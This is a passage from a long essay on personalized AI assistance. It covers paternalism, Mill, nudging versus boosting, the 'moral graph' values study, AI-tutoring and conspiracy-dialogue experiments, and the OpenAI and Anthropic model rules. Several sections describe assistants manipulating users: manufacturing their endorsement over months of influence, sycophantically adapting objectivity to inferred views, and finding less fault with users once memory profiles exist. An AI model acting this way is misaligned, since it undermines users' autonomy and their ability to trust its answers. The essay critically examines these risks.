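The simplest way to judge help is by the user's stated goal. Dana asked for a fixed paragraph, so the assistant should fix it. This respects her and is easy to check. Economics has a long tradition of measuring welfare similarly, by how far people get what they prefer. But stated goals can be shallow. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that people's preferences may rest on false information, or may have shrunk to fit their circumstances, as Amartya Sen argued. Dana may ask only for corrections because a teacher once told her she would never write well. Ji adds that when a goal is still forming, progress towards it is a poor measure of help. Dana has also stated two goals, one in January and one in March, and the assistant can't use this standard to choose between them.

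Another standard is what Dana would endorse if she knew the effects and had time to think. She would probably be glad that the assistant fixed today's paragraph, but sorry to discover at the end of the year that it had fixed every paragraph. By this standard, the assistant should fix today's paragraph and mention the pattern when she is less busy. That seems right, and Anthropic's published rules apply a similar test to users' reliance on Claude.

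But a helper can itself cause the endorsement. If the assistant spent months telling Dana that clever people delegate their writing, she might agree even after careful reflection. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) makes this objection to Frankfurt, arguing that being satisfied with one's desires isn't enough for freedom, because it also matters how one came to be satisfied. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that after a long conversation it is hard to distinguish what users wanted from what they merely accepted when a model suggested it. Waiting for the influence to wear off doesn't always help. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise that still had detectable effects on people's values four weeks later.

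A stricter test is whether Dana would still endorse the change if she knew exactly how the assistant had brought it about. Honest teaching passes this test, but flattery usually doesn't. Months of influence could also affect what she thinks of the method, so the test isn't foolproof. An outsider's opinion offers some protection, but the security guard apparently had nobody to ask.

The last standard avoids the problem by not relying on Dana's opinion. Sen and Martha Nussbaum judge how well a person's life is going by that person's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. Being able to put one's own thoughts into words plausibly belongs on any list of important capabilities. If so, an assistant that leaves Dana unable to write has failed her, even if she is content and grateful.

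An objective standard like this can be used to justify paternalism, which is interfering with people for their own good. A company that thought it knew what a good life contains could try to improve users who hadn't asked, and could apply one list to hundreds of millions of people. Ji describes work by London and Heidari that tries to prevent this by counting AI assistance as beneficial when it expands people's effective opportunities to pursue their own life plans without paternalism, coercion or deception. The idea of a capability also limits paternalism, because a capability is an option, and someone who can write well may still hand the job to an assistant. But Dana has to spend time gaining the capability, and she may have better uses for that time.

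### Mill and his critics

In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic case against paternalism, John Stuart Mill argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. He accepted reasoning and pleading with people, so by his principle the assistant may tell Dana that she isn't learning anything. Refusing to fix her paragraph until she has done an exercise is harder to classify. She could use another assistant, but at ten to twelve the refusal comes close to compulsion.

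Mill thought people usually know their own circumstances better than anyone who wants to manage them. In his chapter on individuality, he added that judgment and self-control, like muscles, grow only with use. He wrote that a person who lets others choose his plan of life needs no faculty but the "ape-like one of imitation". He also wanted people to try many "experiments of living" so that everyone could see which worked.

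This argument counts against the assistant deciding that Dana must learn, which takes a choice away from her, and also against it always writing for her, which takes away the exercise that would make her a better judge of writing. Mill would probably have wanted the assistant to explain both options and let her decide.

Defenders of mild paternalism reply that Mill expects too much of people's choices. Some start from his own exception, which allows someone to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Joel Feinberg developed this into "soft" paternalism, which permits interference when a choice isn't informed or voluntary. That hardly applies to Dana, who knows what she is asking for.

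Gerald Dworkin argued in 1972 that rational people would agree in advance to some limits on themselves, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Dana could do the same by telling the assistant in January not to rewrite anything until she has tried twice. If the assistant held her to this in March, it would be favouring one of her own choices over another, which is much easier to defend than imposing its own. She would still need a way out, because in January she couldn't foresee every deadline.

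Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein reply that nobody can avoid influencing choices. A cafeteria has to put some dish first, so it may as well choose the order that leaves diners better off "as judged by themselves" and keep every dish on the menu. An assistant also has to do something by default with a muddled paragraph. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a helper can stay neutral, but it doesn't answer Mill's point about exercise, since people can have excellent defaults all their lives and never learn to choose. "As judged by themselves" also brings back the problem of manufactured endorsement, because the helper may have influenced the judgment.

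### Nudging and boosting

Thaler and Sunstein's method is the nudge, which steers people's choices by changing the setting, while leaving them free to choose otherwise. *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) gives examples such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out, putting healthier food at eye level, and telling taxpayers that most people pay on time. It contrasts nudges with boosts, which build people's competences.

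Herzog and Hertwig, in *Kompetenzen mit Boosts stärken*, describe a boost for reading about health risks, which is the habit of asking for the absolute risks whenever someone quotes a relative one. A 100% increase in risk sounds alarming, but it may mean a rise from 1 woman in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000.

One way to tell a nudge from a boost is to take it away. People tend to go back to their old behaviour when a nudge stops, but they keep a skill they have learned. Showing Dana where a reader would get lost, with the full rewrite one click further away, would be a nudge. If the assistant taught her to write down in one line, before drafting anything, what the reader should do, that would be a boost, and she could use it with pen and paper.

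Boosts fit better than nudges with what Mill valued. They need the learner's cooperation, so Dana can refuse one by ignoring it, and she can usually see what it is for. The case for nudging depends on the assumption that people's weaknesses as decision-makers are widespread and hard to change, which Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff dispute. But boosts take time, and nobody can become competent at everything. Most employees are better off with a sensible default pension than with a course on investment funds. Someone also has to decide which competence to build, and experiments are needed to test whether an assistant's lessons build it.

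### The moral graph

All three standards become harder to apply when the change is in someone's values instead of a skill. Chidi might come to think that candour requires more than bluntness. An assistant that encouraged this could be helping him grow or just replacing his values with its maker's. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to find out whether ordinary people can agree on which changes in values are improvements. OpenAI funded the work, which aimed to produce a set of values for training a model.

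They borrowed a definition from Taylor, that values are criteria people use in choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion expresses a value. The study then went through these steps:

1. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. A Christian girl was considering an abortion, a parent had a ten-year-old who refused to do his homework, or someone wanted to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.
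2. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asked what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If participants replied with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked what good thing the rule protected, when they had lived by it themselves, or what someone they admired would pay attention to.
3. The chatbot summarized the replies on a "values card" with a title, a short description and a list of things to pay attention to. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied.
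4. GPT-4 looked for cards that might be better and worse versions of the same value, and wrote stories about a fictional person who moved from one to the other.
5. Participants each read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser.
6. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting map of values and arrows is the moral graph.

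Here, one value is "wiser" than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with something else that matters.

The cards are more specific than single words. "Honesty", for instance, became at least three values: matching one's claims to the evidence, phrasing things so that the listener understands and can respond, and saying what feels true even when it is risky. Chidi's candour sounds most like the third, and the colleague might have fewer complaints about the second.

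To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, the method Google devised for ranking web pages. A value scores higher when arrows lead to it from values that themselves score high. Suppose participants agree that A is wiser than B and that D is wiser than A. If each value starts with 1 point and passes on 85% of its score (a common setting), then

B = 1
A = 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85
D = 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 ≈ 2.57

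A and D have one arrow each, so a simple count would rank them equally. PageRank puts D first because D improves on a value that was already an improvement.

### What 500 Americans agreed on

The 500 participants matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation, and typically took 15 minutes. Nearly all (97%) ended up with a values card. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop in which the arrows led back to where they started. About 89% of participants felt well represented. The researchers also showed people their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought their value was in a fair position. The summary in Edelman and colleagues makes a broader claim, that 89% considered both the process and its output fair.

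Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the graph would give weight to relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. They found 60 conversations in which a participant said she had had or considered an abortion. The value these women mentioned most often, "informed autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. The evidence is encouraging but thin, because that value came up in only about 13 of the 60 conversations.

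The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote each one to make moving from one value to another look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants then said whether it was. They may have been responding to good storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's bias could affect the result and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A fairer test would also show some participants a story about the opposite move, from the supposedly wiser value to the other one. If they approved of that too, the graph's arrow between the two values would be weak evidence that one is wiser. Until someone runs such a test, critics can object that the stories produced the agreement the graph records.

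The interviews may also remove some of the disagreement they are meant to resolve. In one example from the paper, the rule of following a religious leader's word becomes a wish to help the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. Many people on both sides could accept that, but a participant who thinks abortion is murder is making a claim about what the girl may do, and the card leaves that claim out. Participants who began with more ideological statements felt just as well represented by their cards as other participants did. This is some evidence against the worry, but people can be happy with a description of what they care about and still think it omits the main point.

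The study also covered only one country and three questions, and did not train a model. The researchers expect that in some conflicts, especially over power, the two sides will not agree on a wiser value, and they suggest voting or separate models for those cases. Li is concerned more generally that if people have to state their own values, communities with the time and institutions to do it well may get better-aligned AI than those without.

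### Thicker descriptions of values

In later work, the group mostly argues for describing values in more detail. Edelman and colleagues start from philosophers' distinction between thin words such as "bad", which only evaluate, and thick ones such as "cruel", which also describe. A list of preferences is similarly thin, because it shows what someone chose but not whether they chose it out of love, habit or addiction. Written principles are often nearly as thin. A model instructed to be helpful could give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas without the answers, and any of these could be called helpful.

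They propose "thick models of value", which would record why a value matters to someone and how it relates to their other values, without fixing which values people should hold. For example, honesty and tact may both be ways of respecting the person one is talking to, which helps explain when each should come first. Chidi could accept that as a better understanding of candour rather than a reason to value it less. The same information might help an assistant tell a change of values the person would endorse from one caused by pressure or manipulation.

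It is not yet clear whether this would work. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", and they list how to tell real moral assistance from subtle manipulation as an open question. A more detailed record of Dana's values would also give a manipulative assistant more information to exploit.

Still, one part of the method needs no new technology. When someone says they care about "healthy living", Edelman and colleagues would have an assistant ask whether they mean vitality and enjoyment or better test results. It could ask Dana, on a day without a deadline, what she notices when she reads something well written. The assistant can go on fixing her paragraphs if she says nobody has to ask the author what it means, but it should offer to teach her if she says she can see the author thinking.

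## What experiments show about AI that teaches or challenges

If Dana asks for a writing lesson with diagrams because she is a visual learner, she probably does like diagrams, but experiments give little reason to think she will learn more from them. Many teachers would nonetheless take her request as a reason to teach her differently from someone who prefers text.

### Learning styles and the crossover test

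According to the theory of learning styles, people differ in whether they learn best from pictures, speech, text or practical activity. Coffield and others described 71 versions of the idea in 2004, and companies sell schools questionnaires for sorting pupils by style. Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, accepted that people have fairly stable preferences about how to study. What they wanted was evidence that teaching to those preferences improves learning, and they set out what an experiment would have to do:

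1. Sort learners into at least two groups by style.
2. Within each group, assign learners at random to different teaching methods.
3. Give everyone the same test.
4. Show that the method that works best for one group is not the one that works best for the other.

Psychologists call the result in step 4 a crossover. These invented test scores show why it matters.

| | No crossover: diagrams | No crossover: text | Crossover: diagrams | Crossover: text |
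|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who prefer diagrams | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Students who prefer text | 70 | 55 | 60 | 70 |

Without a crossover, both groups learn more from diagrams. If the groups are equally large, the average score is 75 when everyone gets diagrams and 67.5 when each group gets its preferred format. With a crossover, the average is 75 when each group gets its preferred format and 70 when everyone gets the best single format. The gain formula is the same one that applied to tastes, with test scores in place of ratings.

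Pashler and colleagues found only one study that arguably passed. It classified about a third of its students and excluded unusual scores without saying why. In a better-designed study, Massa and Mayer wrote an electronics lesson with extra help as either text or diagrams, and tried nearly 20 ways of telling verbal learners from visual ones. Students did no better with help that matched their style.

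Later reviews disagree about the average effect of matching. *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis* found no gain. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024), in *Is it really a neuromyth?*, combined 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations. But an average gain can appear without a crossover. In the left half of the table, students who get their preferred format average 67.5 and students who get the other format average 65, so matching seems to help even though everyone would do better with diagrams.

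Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger found a crossover, in which both groups of learners did better with instruction matched to their style, in only 11 of 42 comparisons (26%), counting any advantage above zero. If matching had no effect, both groups would come out ahead by chance about a quarter of the time. Only five of the 21 studies met the review's quality standards. Most of the 21 studies also left out learners who had no clear style, and one dropped 73 of its 107 children. The reviewers concluded that the benefit of matching was too small and too rare to justify widespread use.

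Expectations may explain part of it. Moser and Zumbach gave students a learning-styles test and then told them a made-up result. The students did better with material that matched the made-up style, while their real results made no difference. So if an assistant told Dana she was a visual learner, she might learn better from visual material because she had been told she would. The assistant can still draw her diagrams because she likes them, but it shouldn't save a note that she learns badly from text, especially when she wants to learn to write.

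### What the learner already knows

Pashler and colleagues accepted that the best way to teach someone depends on what they already know. In *The expertise reversal effect* (2003), Sweller, Ayres and colleagues reviewed evidence that techniques that work very well with beginners can stop working with experienced learners, and sometimes set them back. A beginner has to keep many unfamiliar ideas in mind at once, so detailed guidance leaves more attention for the ones that matter. Someone who knows the subject has already organized those ideas in long-term memory. *Rethinking pre-training* explains that the same guidance is redundant for that person and can distract them.

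Unlike learning styles, prior knowledge changes which way of teaching works better. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and others of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners who knew little did about 0.5 standard deviations better with a lot of support than with a little, but those who knew a lot did about 0.4 worse.

Individual studies are less consistent than these averages suggest. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* cites one in which worked examples were particularly effective for students who already knew more. The effect is also weaker in languages and the humanities, which are closer than mathematics to Dana's paragraphs. Because knowledge comes in degrees, an assistant can't learn from research exactly when to withdraw its help.

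An assistant can also adapt its examples. *Learning in Context* (2025) reports that students learned more when a language model tied the material to their own backgrounds, because they spent less effort understanding an unfamiliar setting. For Dana, that would mean practising on her own reports instead of sample essays about penguins.

### Answers pitched at the user's level

In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Siyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of adaptation on people at work, using an assistant that answered questions about a business software product. It gave novices plain, detailed explanations with step-by-step directions, and experts short, technical answers. Thirteen users of the product each took two ten-minute tests on it, one with the adapted assistant and one with the ordinary version.

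On questions where participants consulted the assistant, novices' average score rose from 49% to 56% and experts' from 68% to 74%, while the average for people in between fell from 56% to 51%. With four or five people in each group, a single participant could account for any of these changes. With the adapted assistant, participants felt less rushed and more successful and reported less effort, but also more mental demand and frustration. The sum of the six workload measures fell by only about 2%.

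Siyan and colleagues suspect that the adapted answers took too long to arrive and were too long for novices to read under a time limit. When four of the novices later compared answers with no time limit, they preferred the adapted ones about four times out of five. So the same beginner may want a full explanation on one day and a quick answer on another, as Dana does. The researchers recommend letting users control this, which seems right, because an assistant can't tell from a user's skill level how soon they need the answer.

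Guessing a user's level of expertise is difficult too. The researchers based it on people's job roles and experience, but also checked whether an assistant could infer it from their messages. Experts wrote longer questions with more jargon in ordinary use, but in the tests novices did, because they copied the wording of the exam. An assistant that relied on these cues in the tests would have given its shortest and most technical answers to the novices, who were least able to follow them.

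Helpfulness ratings wouldn't have been a reliable way to detect the mistake. *ExPerT* (2026), which infers users' expertise from their questions and typing, found that less expert users had a harder time with their tasks, but users at every level rated the assistant similarly helpful.

### The mathematics experiment in Turkey

Siyan's participants had the assistant throughout, so their scores show what they could do with help rather than what they learned. Measuring learning requires testing people after the help is removed. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, reports such a test with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school.

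Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. The teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or computers. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had practised. The researchers assigned each classroom to one of three kinds of help during practice:

- the textbook and course notes;
- a plain chatbot, built on GPT-4, with instructions to act as a tutor;
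- a tutor version of the same chatbot, whose instructions also contained correct solutions and common mistakes from the teachers, and told it to give hints without giving away the answer.

The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives these estimated scores out of 100.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
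| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with the plain chatbot did 48% better during practice and 17% worse on the exam than students who had only books. Those with the tutor version did 127% better during practice than the books-only group and about the same on the exam.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking that practice is for. The chatbot's mistakes don't seem to explain the harm, though they were common. When the researchers sent it the students' most frequent message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. Logical errors, its most frequent kind, lowered practice scores but made no significant difference to how students did on the matching exam problem. If students did use the chatbot as a crutch, a more accurate one wouldn't prevent the harm, and might make it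 worse by giving them less reason to check the work.

Students who used the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less than others, and those who used the tutor version wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* adds that even high achievers were too optimistic. A developer who asked these students for ratings would have learned almost nothing about the harm.

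The tutor version had both correct solutions and instructions to give hints, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two protected its users. Each exam came straight after practice, so the effect over a whole year is unknown. The tutor version also only avoided harm, since its users more than doubled their practice scores but learned no more than students with a textbook.

### Results that point the other way

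Other AI tutors have produced learning gains. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but its lead over the human-hint group could have been due to chance.

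KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes a tutor that physics lecturer Gregory Kestin developed for his own course. Its instructions were to write no more than a few sentences, give away one step at a time, and encourage students to try a step before seeing the answer. The Turkish tutor version had a similar design but produced no gain. The Harvard students were older and had chosen a demanding university, so they may have been more prepared to do the thinking, but this is a guess.

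Reports from 2026 are also mixed. *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem* found that grades rose at a Houston pharmacy college after it introduced AI tutors for four courses, and that students were highly satisfied. But the study compared different year groups, so a stronger intake or an easier exam could also explain the higher grades. The students' satisfaction is weak evidence that they learned more, since the Turkish students misjudged their own learning.

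*GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education* compared future chemistry teachers who prepared for class with generative AI and those who prepared by reading. The AI group had a better attitude to learning at the end, but the reading group designed better lessons. The study didn't assign students at random, but it shows the same gap between how people feel about help and how well they perform. FutureEd reports on another working paper from June 2026, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, whose co-author Rismanchian worries that students are leaving the mental work to AI in writing and science as well as in word problems.

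A more capable model may not by itself help students learn more. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and studies that used ChatGPT-4, perhaps because the tasks rarely needed the stronger model. Today's models are far ahead of both, so the finding is weak evidence of how well they could explain a subject. But it is consistent with the view that learning depends on whether the student or the machine does the exercise.

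In a review for educators, Microsoft (2025) distinguishes the needs of education from those of industry, where researchers first studied the benefits of language models. Finishing a report in half the time helps an employee, but a student who finishes an exercise that quickly may not have learned what it was meant to teach.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Eli needs a correction more than a skill. Before 2024, many psychologists would have been pessimistic about correcting people who firmly believed a conspiracy theory. According to influential theories, such beliefs meet psychological needs and so resist evidence.

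Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to change believers' minds had used evidence that wasn't compelling enough or didn't address what each believer found convincing. In their experiments, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory described it to GPT-4 Turbo and gave their evidence for it. The model replied to those particular claims over several exchanges.

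Costello and colleagues found that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. This held even for people whose beliefs were deeply entrenched. The conversations also weakened belief in other conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed. But a 20% drop would only take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and they would probably still call themselves a believer.

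Several of the same researchers have since tested the method on a harder subject, antisemitic conspiracy theories, which are centuries old and central to prejudice against Jews. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report that it works there too. This makes it less likely that the original result depended on choosing beliefs that were easy to change, though a success by researchers with no stake in the method would be stronger evidence.

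The model combined two of the three responses by holding everyone to the same facts while adapting its explanation to each user. A user who distrusts an official report because of a date needs a different reply from one who distrusts it because of a photograph, but both replies should give the same account of what happened.

### What would have made it manipulation

In the stock-market experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the assistant used people's circumstances to argue for a ranking it had been assigned. Costello's model instead responded to the reasons people had given for their belief. An answer to those reasons bears on whether the belief is true, but a person's age or job usually doesn't.

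The model's evidence was also accurate. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. This accuracy matters more than how long the effect lasted, because lasting influence is good for the user only if the beliefs that last are true. A change that lasts two months is unlikely to have been mere politeness towards the chatbot, but people can also hold false beliefs that long, or even for life.

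The same conversations would have been manipulative if the model had invented evidence, hidden the best opposing arguments, or used someone's loneliness to make agreement feel like friendship. Few people would endorse a change of mind if they learned it had been produced in these ways, but they would have little reason to object if they learned that the model had answered their claims with checkable facts.

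A harder problem is that the researchers decided in advance that the model should reduce belief. Some conspiracies have been real, and a model instructed to argue against a theory might do so just as fluently when the theory is true. An assistant that challenges users therefore needs to aim for accuracy about the evidence, which includes admitting when the user has a point.

### Dana's lesson and Eli's mistake

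On Dana's free afternoon, the assistant could first show her one of her own muddled paragraphs beside a clear version, with the reason for each change. It could then give her another paragraph to redraft and mark where a reader would get lost, without writing the new sentences for her. As she improves, it should mark fewer of these places.

Neither of them can judge Dana's progress by how the lessons feel, but once a month she could write a paragraph without help and compare it with the previous month's. This plan goes beyond the evidence, since most of the experiments covered topics with right and wrong answers, and none involved teaching people to write clearer paragraphs. The monthly paragraph would at least show whether the plan was working for her.

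With Eli, the assistant should decline to write the threat, explain the law and where he can check it, and ask why he thought the law let him dock the pay. A former employer may have done it in another country, or the company handbook may seem to permit it. The assistant's reply should depend on his reason, but the law is the same in either case. If he later cites an exception in the statute, the assistant should check it and change its answer if he is right.

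The assistant could easily get Eli to the right conclusion by worse means, such as telling him that managers go to prison for this or bringing up a fear of losing his job that it had saved in memory months before. His colleague would still get the full day's pay. But Eli would have swapped one false belief for another, and once he found out about the exaggeration, he might stop believing the part that was true.

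## Who sets the limits: the published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic

When an assistant declines to write Eli's threat, it applies a limit chosen by its developer, not by Eli or his colleague. The developer also decided how far the assistant will adapt to Ana, Ben and Chidi. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, so outsiders can see how each company treats differences in tastes, norms, values and skills.

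### Kirk's three tiers

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed the first framework for such limits in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023). ChatGPT was then a few months old and remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. The researchers expected developers to start training models on each user's feedback and tried to list the consequences.

| | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| For the user | Efficiency, autonomy, empathy and companionship | The effort of giving feedback, over-reliance, reinforced biases, profiling, treating the model as a person, loss of privacy |
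| For society | Accessibility, better representation, wider participation in shaping AI, productivity | Unequal access, polarization, malicious use, job losses, environmental damage |

Later experiments have supported some of these worries. For example, models found less fault with users once they had a memory profile of them. But the list doesn't assign weights to its items, so a developer can't use it to decide how much risk of dependence to accept for the sake of a lonely user's companionship.

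Kirk and colleagues then divided the power to set limits into three tiers:

1. Governments set restrictions that nobody can change, such as a ban on producing illegal material.
2. The organization that offers the model adds its own restrictions and requirements. One might forbid swearing and another allow it.
3. Each user tailors the model within the first two tiers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both now fix some rules for everyone and allow others to be adjusted. Since September 2025, OpenAI has ranked instructions in five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation, while a guideline is a default that is easily overridden. Anthropic has a short list of hard constraints that apply to everyone. Within these, operators (businesses that build products on Claude) can adjust the model's behaviour, and users can adjust it further within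 the operator's limits. Users also keep a few protections that operators can't remove. For example, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

However, Kirk and colleagues gave the top tier to governments, whereas each company writes its own. One of the three goals that OpenAI (2025) listed for an earlier version of its rules was to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. This is a normal goal for a company, but a user who is refused can't easily tell whether the refusal protects another person or OpenAI.

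The tiers also sort decisions by who makes them, not by the kind of difference between users. A user on the third tier could ask for shorter sentences or for agreement with a false belief, and the framework would treat both requests alike unless a higher tier ruled one out. The companies' rules cover this in more detail.

### OpenAI's five values

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. In OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that its models increasingly face situations their instructions don't cover, so they need to understand people's intentions and values. The revision groups the rules under five values, which Newsroom America summarizes:

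- faithfulness to human intent, which means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it;
- harm minimization, which means respecting firm safety limits and taking foreseeable consequences into account;
- honesty and transparency about what the model knows, does and is unsure of;
- human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves;
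- care, which covers considering the people a task affects, keeping to the social and professional norms that apply, and doing work others can depend on.

OpenAI calls the first value the foundation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the values often conflict. His *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes OpenAI's passage on the conflict that matters most for personalization. A model that follows instructions literally, or aims for immediate approval, will fail people in the cases they didn't foresee, but a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own.

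OpenAI gives an example close to Chidi's case, in which someone asks for help with an angry email they might regret sending. The model may raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. In effect, OpenAI accepts the standard of what a person would endorse on reflection but, in line with Mill, leaves the reflecting to the person.

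### Memory and its audience

A new subsection of OpenAI's Model Spec, "Consider context carefully", covers what GPT should do with past conversations, saved memories, files and tool results. KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals, summarizes it in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

GPT should not use or mention information merely because it is available. It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, that GPT has misread it, or that the wrong person will see it. It should not treat a single request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. That would rule out the note about learning French that a system made after one translation request. GPT should also keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and it should not claim to have saved or deleted something when it doesn't know whether it has.

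GPT should state its assumption or ask the user when a matter is unclear or sensitive, or when a mistake could have serious consequences. In OpenAI's example, an agent that pays invoices automatically should check with the user before paying one whose bank details have changed.

OpenAI also asks for "contextual integrity", which means that information suited to one setting may not belong in another. In the Spec's example, a woman tells GPT that she is pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy. Signing an insurance letter "Rambo" is a less serious version of the same mistake, because it shows the insurer something meant for a private conversation.

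The most demanding rule is that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization. Human raters often found personalized answers no better than generic ones, so models were far from meeting this rule. Users can't easily check whether personalization helped, because they normally see only one answer. KIberblick suggests asking the model why it personalized a reply, since OpenAI requires an accurate explanation. That is worth trying, but the model's explanation can be plausible and still wrong. Asking the same question with memory switched off is a better test.

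### What a cue can change and what needs a request

Memory gives an assistant many cues about what a user would like, so OpenAI needs to say which parts of an answer may adapt to them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lets tone and style shift on implicit cues, but allows truthfulness and objectivity to change only when someone explicitly asks, such as a user who wants a one-sided speech for a debating club.

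This distinction is similar to the one between taste and belief. If Ana always writes in short sentences, GPT can start to do the same without being told. But if her messages suggest that she votes Green, it should still describe an energy policy as it would for anyone else.

The October revision keeps the distinction, at least for objectivity. Newsroom America reports that style should adapt to people's preferences, while objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can ask GPT to take a particular perspective, but GPT should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they want to hear. This rule directly addresses the perspective sycophancy that Jain and colleagues found.

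A related rule from 2025 said that personalization could not override any principle above guideline level. KIberblick describes the October limit as a ban on letting inferred preferences override explicit instructions from the same level or a higher one. The difference matters when neither the developer nor the user has said anything about objectivity, and the user's saved memories suggest strong political opinions. The 2025 rule would have covered this case, but the October limit doesn't, because there is no explicit instruction for the inferred preference to override.

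However, other parts of the revised Spec lead to the same result. Mowshowitz reports that users can still override user-level principles only explicitly, and that implicit cues can override only guidelines. An inferred preference is an implicit cue, so it can change the length of an answer but not its objectivity. A developer who reads only the subsection on context could miss this.

### When style rules disappear

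OpenAI used to describe GPT's manner in some detail. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, mentions a section on a warm, empathetic and helpful default style, and another on formatting, such as when to use bullet points. The October revision drops most of this. That makes sense for matters of taste, since no single style would suit everyone. But GPT must still write in some style for a new user, and with fewer written rules, it is harder for outsiders to tell why it writes as it does.

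Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI removed more than style, since the deleted material included instructions to love humanity, be curious and be kind. He doesn't think loving humanity is a stylistic preference, and would have given it and curiosity more authority. The distinction between a taste and a value supports him, because a user who finds a warm tone irritating can reasonably ask for less of it without asking for less concern. OpenAI could reply that care is now one of its five values, but it defines care mostly as conduct, and Mowshowitz wants a description of character.

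### Norms, agency and the limits of a default

OpenAI's defaults on social norms and human agency come closest to the other two responses, holding users to a common standard and helping them improve. But these are only defaults, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that users and developers can change most of the rules, though OpenAI keeps firm limits for cases where people need protection.

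This gives a sensible result for Ben, because GPT should begin with the form of address his colleague probably expects, and Ben can overrule it. OpenAI places social norms under care for the people affected, which also suits his case, since the colleague is the one who might take offence. But a default of following "relevant" norms depends on the model picking the right norm, and the small models in PACT were poor at identifying which customs local people disagreed about.

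A default of supporting users' agency settles little in Dana's case. If she asks GPT to fix a paragraph ten minutes before a deadline, following her intent and supporting her agency seem to conflict. GPT should fix the paragraph, because her explicit request takes priority over a default. If she has a free afternoon and hasn't asked for a fix, the default gives GPT a reason to offer her a lesson.

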